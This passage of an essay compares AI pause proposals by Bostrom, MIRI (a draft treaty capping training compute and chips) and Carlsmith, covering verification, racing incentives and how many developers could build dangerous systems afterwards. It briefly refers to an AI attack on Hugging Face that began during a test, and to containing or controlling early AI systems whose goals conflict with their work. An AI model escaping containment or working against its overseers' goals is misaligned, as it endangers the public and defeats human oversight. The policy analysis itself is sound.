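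Bostrom prefers this kind of pause because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he admits that leads are now only a few months long. If American and Chinese projects are even, he suggests that both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### MIRI's draft agreement

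*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's alternative as a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until further advances are safe. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

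The draft would restrict three things:

- **Training.** Governments would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.
- **Chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
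- **Research.** Governments would prohibit work on better general-purpose AI algorithms, and on anything that makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of it.

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a project that still tried to build superintelligence.

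Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but consider it unavoidable. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. They also cite an estimate that one discovery, the Transformer, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

### Why MIRI prepares for decades

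Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide supervision.

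MIRI rejects a pause at the threshold because developers can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and might only find out after training it. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. They would also have more chips to find by then, and perhaps secret government data centres.

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument because it began during a test. Under Bostrom's pause, developers delay the launch but keep running experiments, so the pause is much safer than a launch only if they can contain the system while they study it.

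Scher and colleagues also answer the claim that a short pause is enough because AI can do the alignment research. They grant that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but argue that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and that more capable systems are more likely to be dangerous. The early systems would also have to be already aligned, or controllable enough to do useful work even when it conflicts with their goals. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and call the plan an irresponsible gamble.

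This is a good reason not to count on a short pause, but it doesn't show that a long one would succeed. If AI can't do the research, people have to do it, and MIRI itself thinks that could take generations. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to create people who are more intelligent than today's best scientists and could work on alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing human biology, and notes that enhanced people might also seek power.

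Bostrom and MIRI would probably disagree even if they accepted the same numbers. Suppose the launch risk is 99% and falls by only 1% a year. Under Bostrom's basic model, the best choice is to wait about 35 years and then launch at a risk of 69%. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since society takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They would keep waiting as long as the agreement held.

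### Carlsmith's case for a few years

Carlsmith's position falls between the two. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. Given his estimates of the yearly death rate and the risk to civilisation, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks would be quite easy at first. But he warns against demanding formal proof or near-certainty of safety before anyone continues, because the other dangers keep accumulating.

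He also thinks a few years is about the longest pause governments could reliably get. Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, he worries that better algorithms will let smaller developers catch up with leaders who hold back. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up again. The monitoring needed to rule out secret research worldwide could itself be frightening.

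Carlsmith also considers how a pause should end. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's safety case and approve the next step without telling competitors how the company's system works. This is much harder between the United States and China. Inspectors would need to see sensitive details, and each country would suspect some inspectors of passing those details to the other's secret projects. A treaty that stops all AI development avoids this problem only until someone wants to continue.

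He would therefore prefer standing rules that require developers to meet a safety standard before each new step, rather than one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Governments would build the means to slow or stop development now and decide how much to use them as they learn more. He supports serious work on international restraint, but rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical research and campaign only for a ban.

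### Whether everyone would stop

Both proposals depend on rivals holding back. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals will always race. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if it is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to your risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each country then has a reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

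This gives treaties a better chance than a prisoner's dilemma would, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. That advantage disappears if one government doesn't believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk at 1% however fast anyone goes, for example, has little to lose by rushing, and its rivals may feel forced to follow.

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign the full agreement. They propose starting with transparency and other small steps towards it. Carlsmith adds that political will could change quickly once AI begins to transform people's lives. He cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as a sign of what countries can do in an emergency.

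Bostrom lists ways that attempts to pause could do harm even if they attract support. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A temporary ban could become permanent by default, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

The power needed to enforce a halt is also dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Carlsmith agrees that both paths could concentrate power, but he is less sure which is worse. He worries especially about plans in which one country uses AI to gain military dominance and then forces the rest of the world to stop.

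### What each proposal does to the number of draws

A halt before the threshold delays the start of the window. While it holds, the only risk comes from secret projects and countries that refuse to join. If the chance that one of them crosses the threshold is 5% a year, the halt has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Researchers would spend that time studying weaker systems, which may not have the faults that matter most.

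A pause at the threshold leaves the window open, but developers risk a catastrophe less often because they study their systems instead of launching them. The remaining risk comes from experiments in a few well-guarded laboratories. These may be much safer than public launches, and what developers learn from them makes later experiments and launches safer too. But the pause fails as soon as one capable developer refuses to join. A halt that begins earlier leaves time to find and stop a project before it becomes dangerous.

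More developers might be able to build a dangerous system when either policy ended than when it began. Assume again that a dozen organisations can afford the first such system at $1 billion, and that the number grows fivefold whenever the cost falls tenfold. Assume too that chips do twice as many calculations per dollar every two years. After a 20-year halt that stopped algorithms from improving, the system would cost about $1 million, and roughly 1,500 organisations could afford it. After a 1.3-year pause during which algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, about 45 could afford it.

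If restrictions expired after 20 years and every organisation made one draw, each draw's chance of catastrophe would have to be about 125 times lower than before to keep the expected number of catastrophes the same. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by keeping controls on chips and allowing only a supervised project to continue. The halt would then end with one developer, whose methods everyone else would have to trust. Bostrom's pause has no such arrangement. It would need either the first system launched to be safe and then protect the world from the other 44 developers, or all of those developers to adopt whatever made the first one safe.
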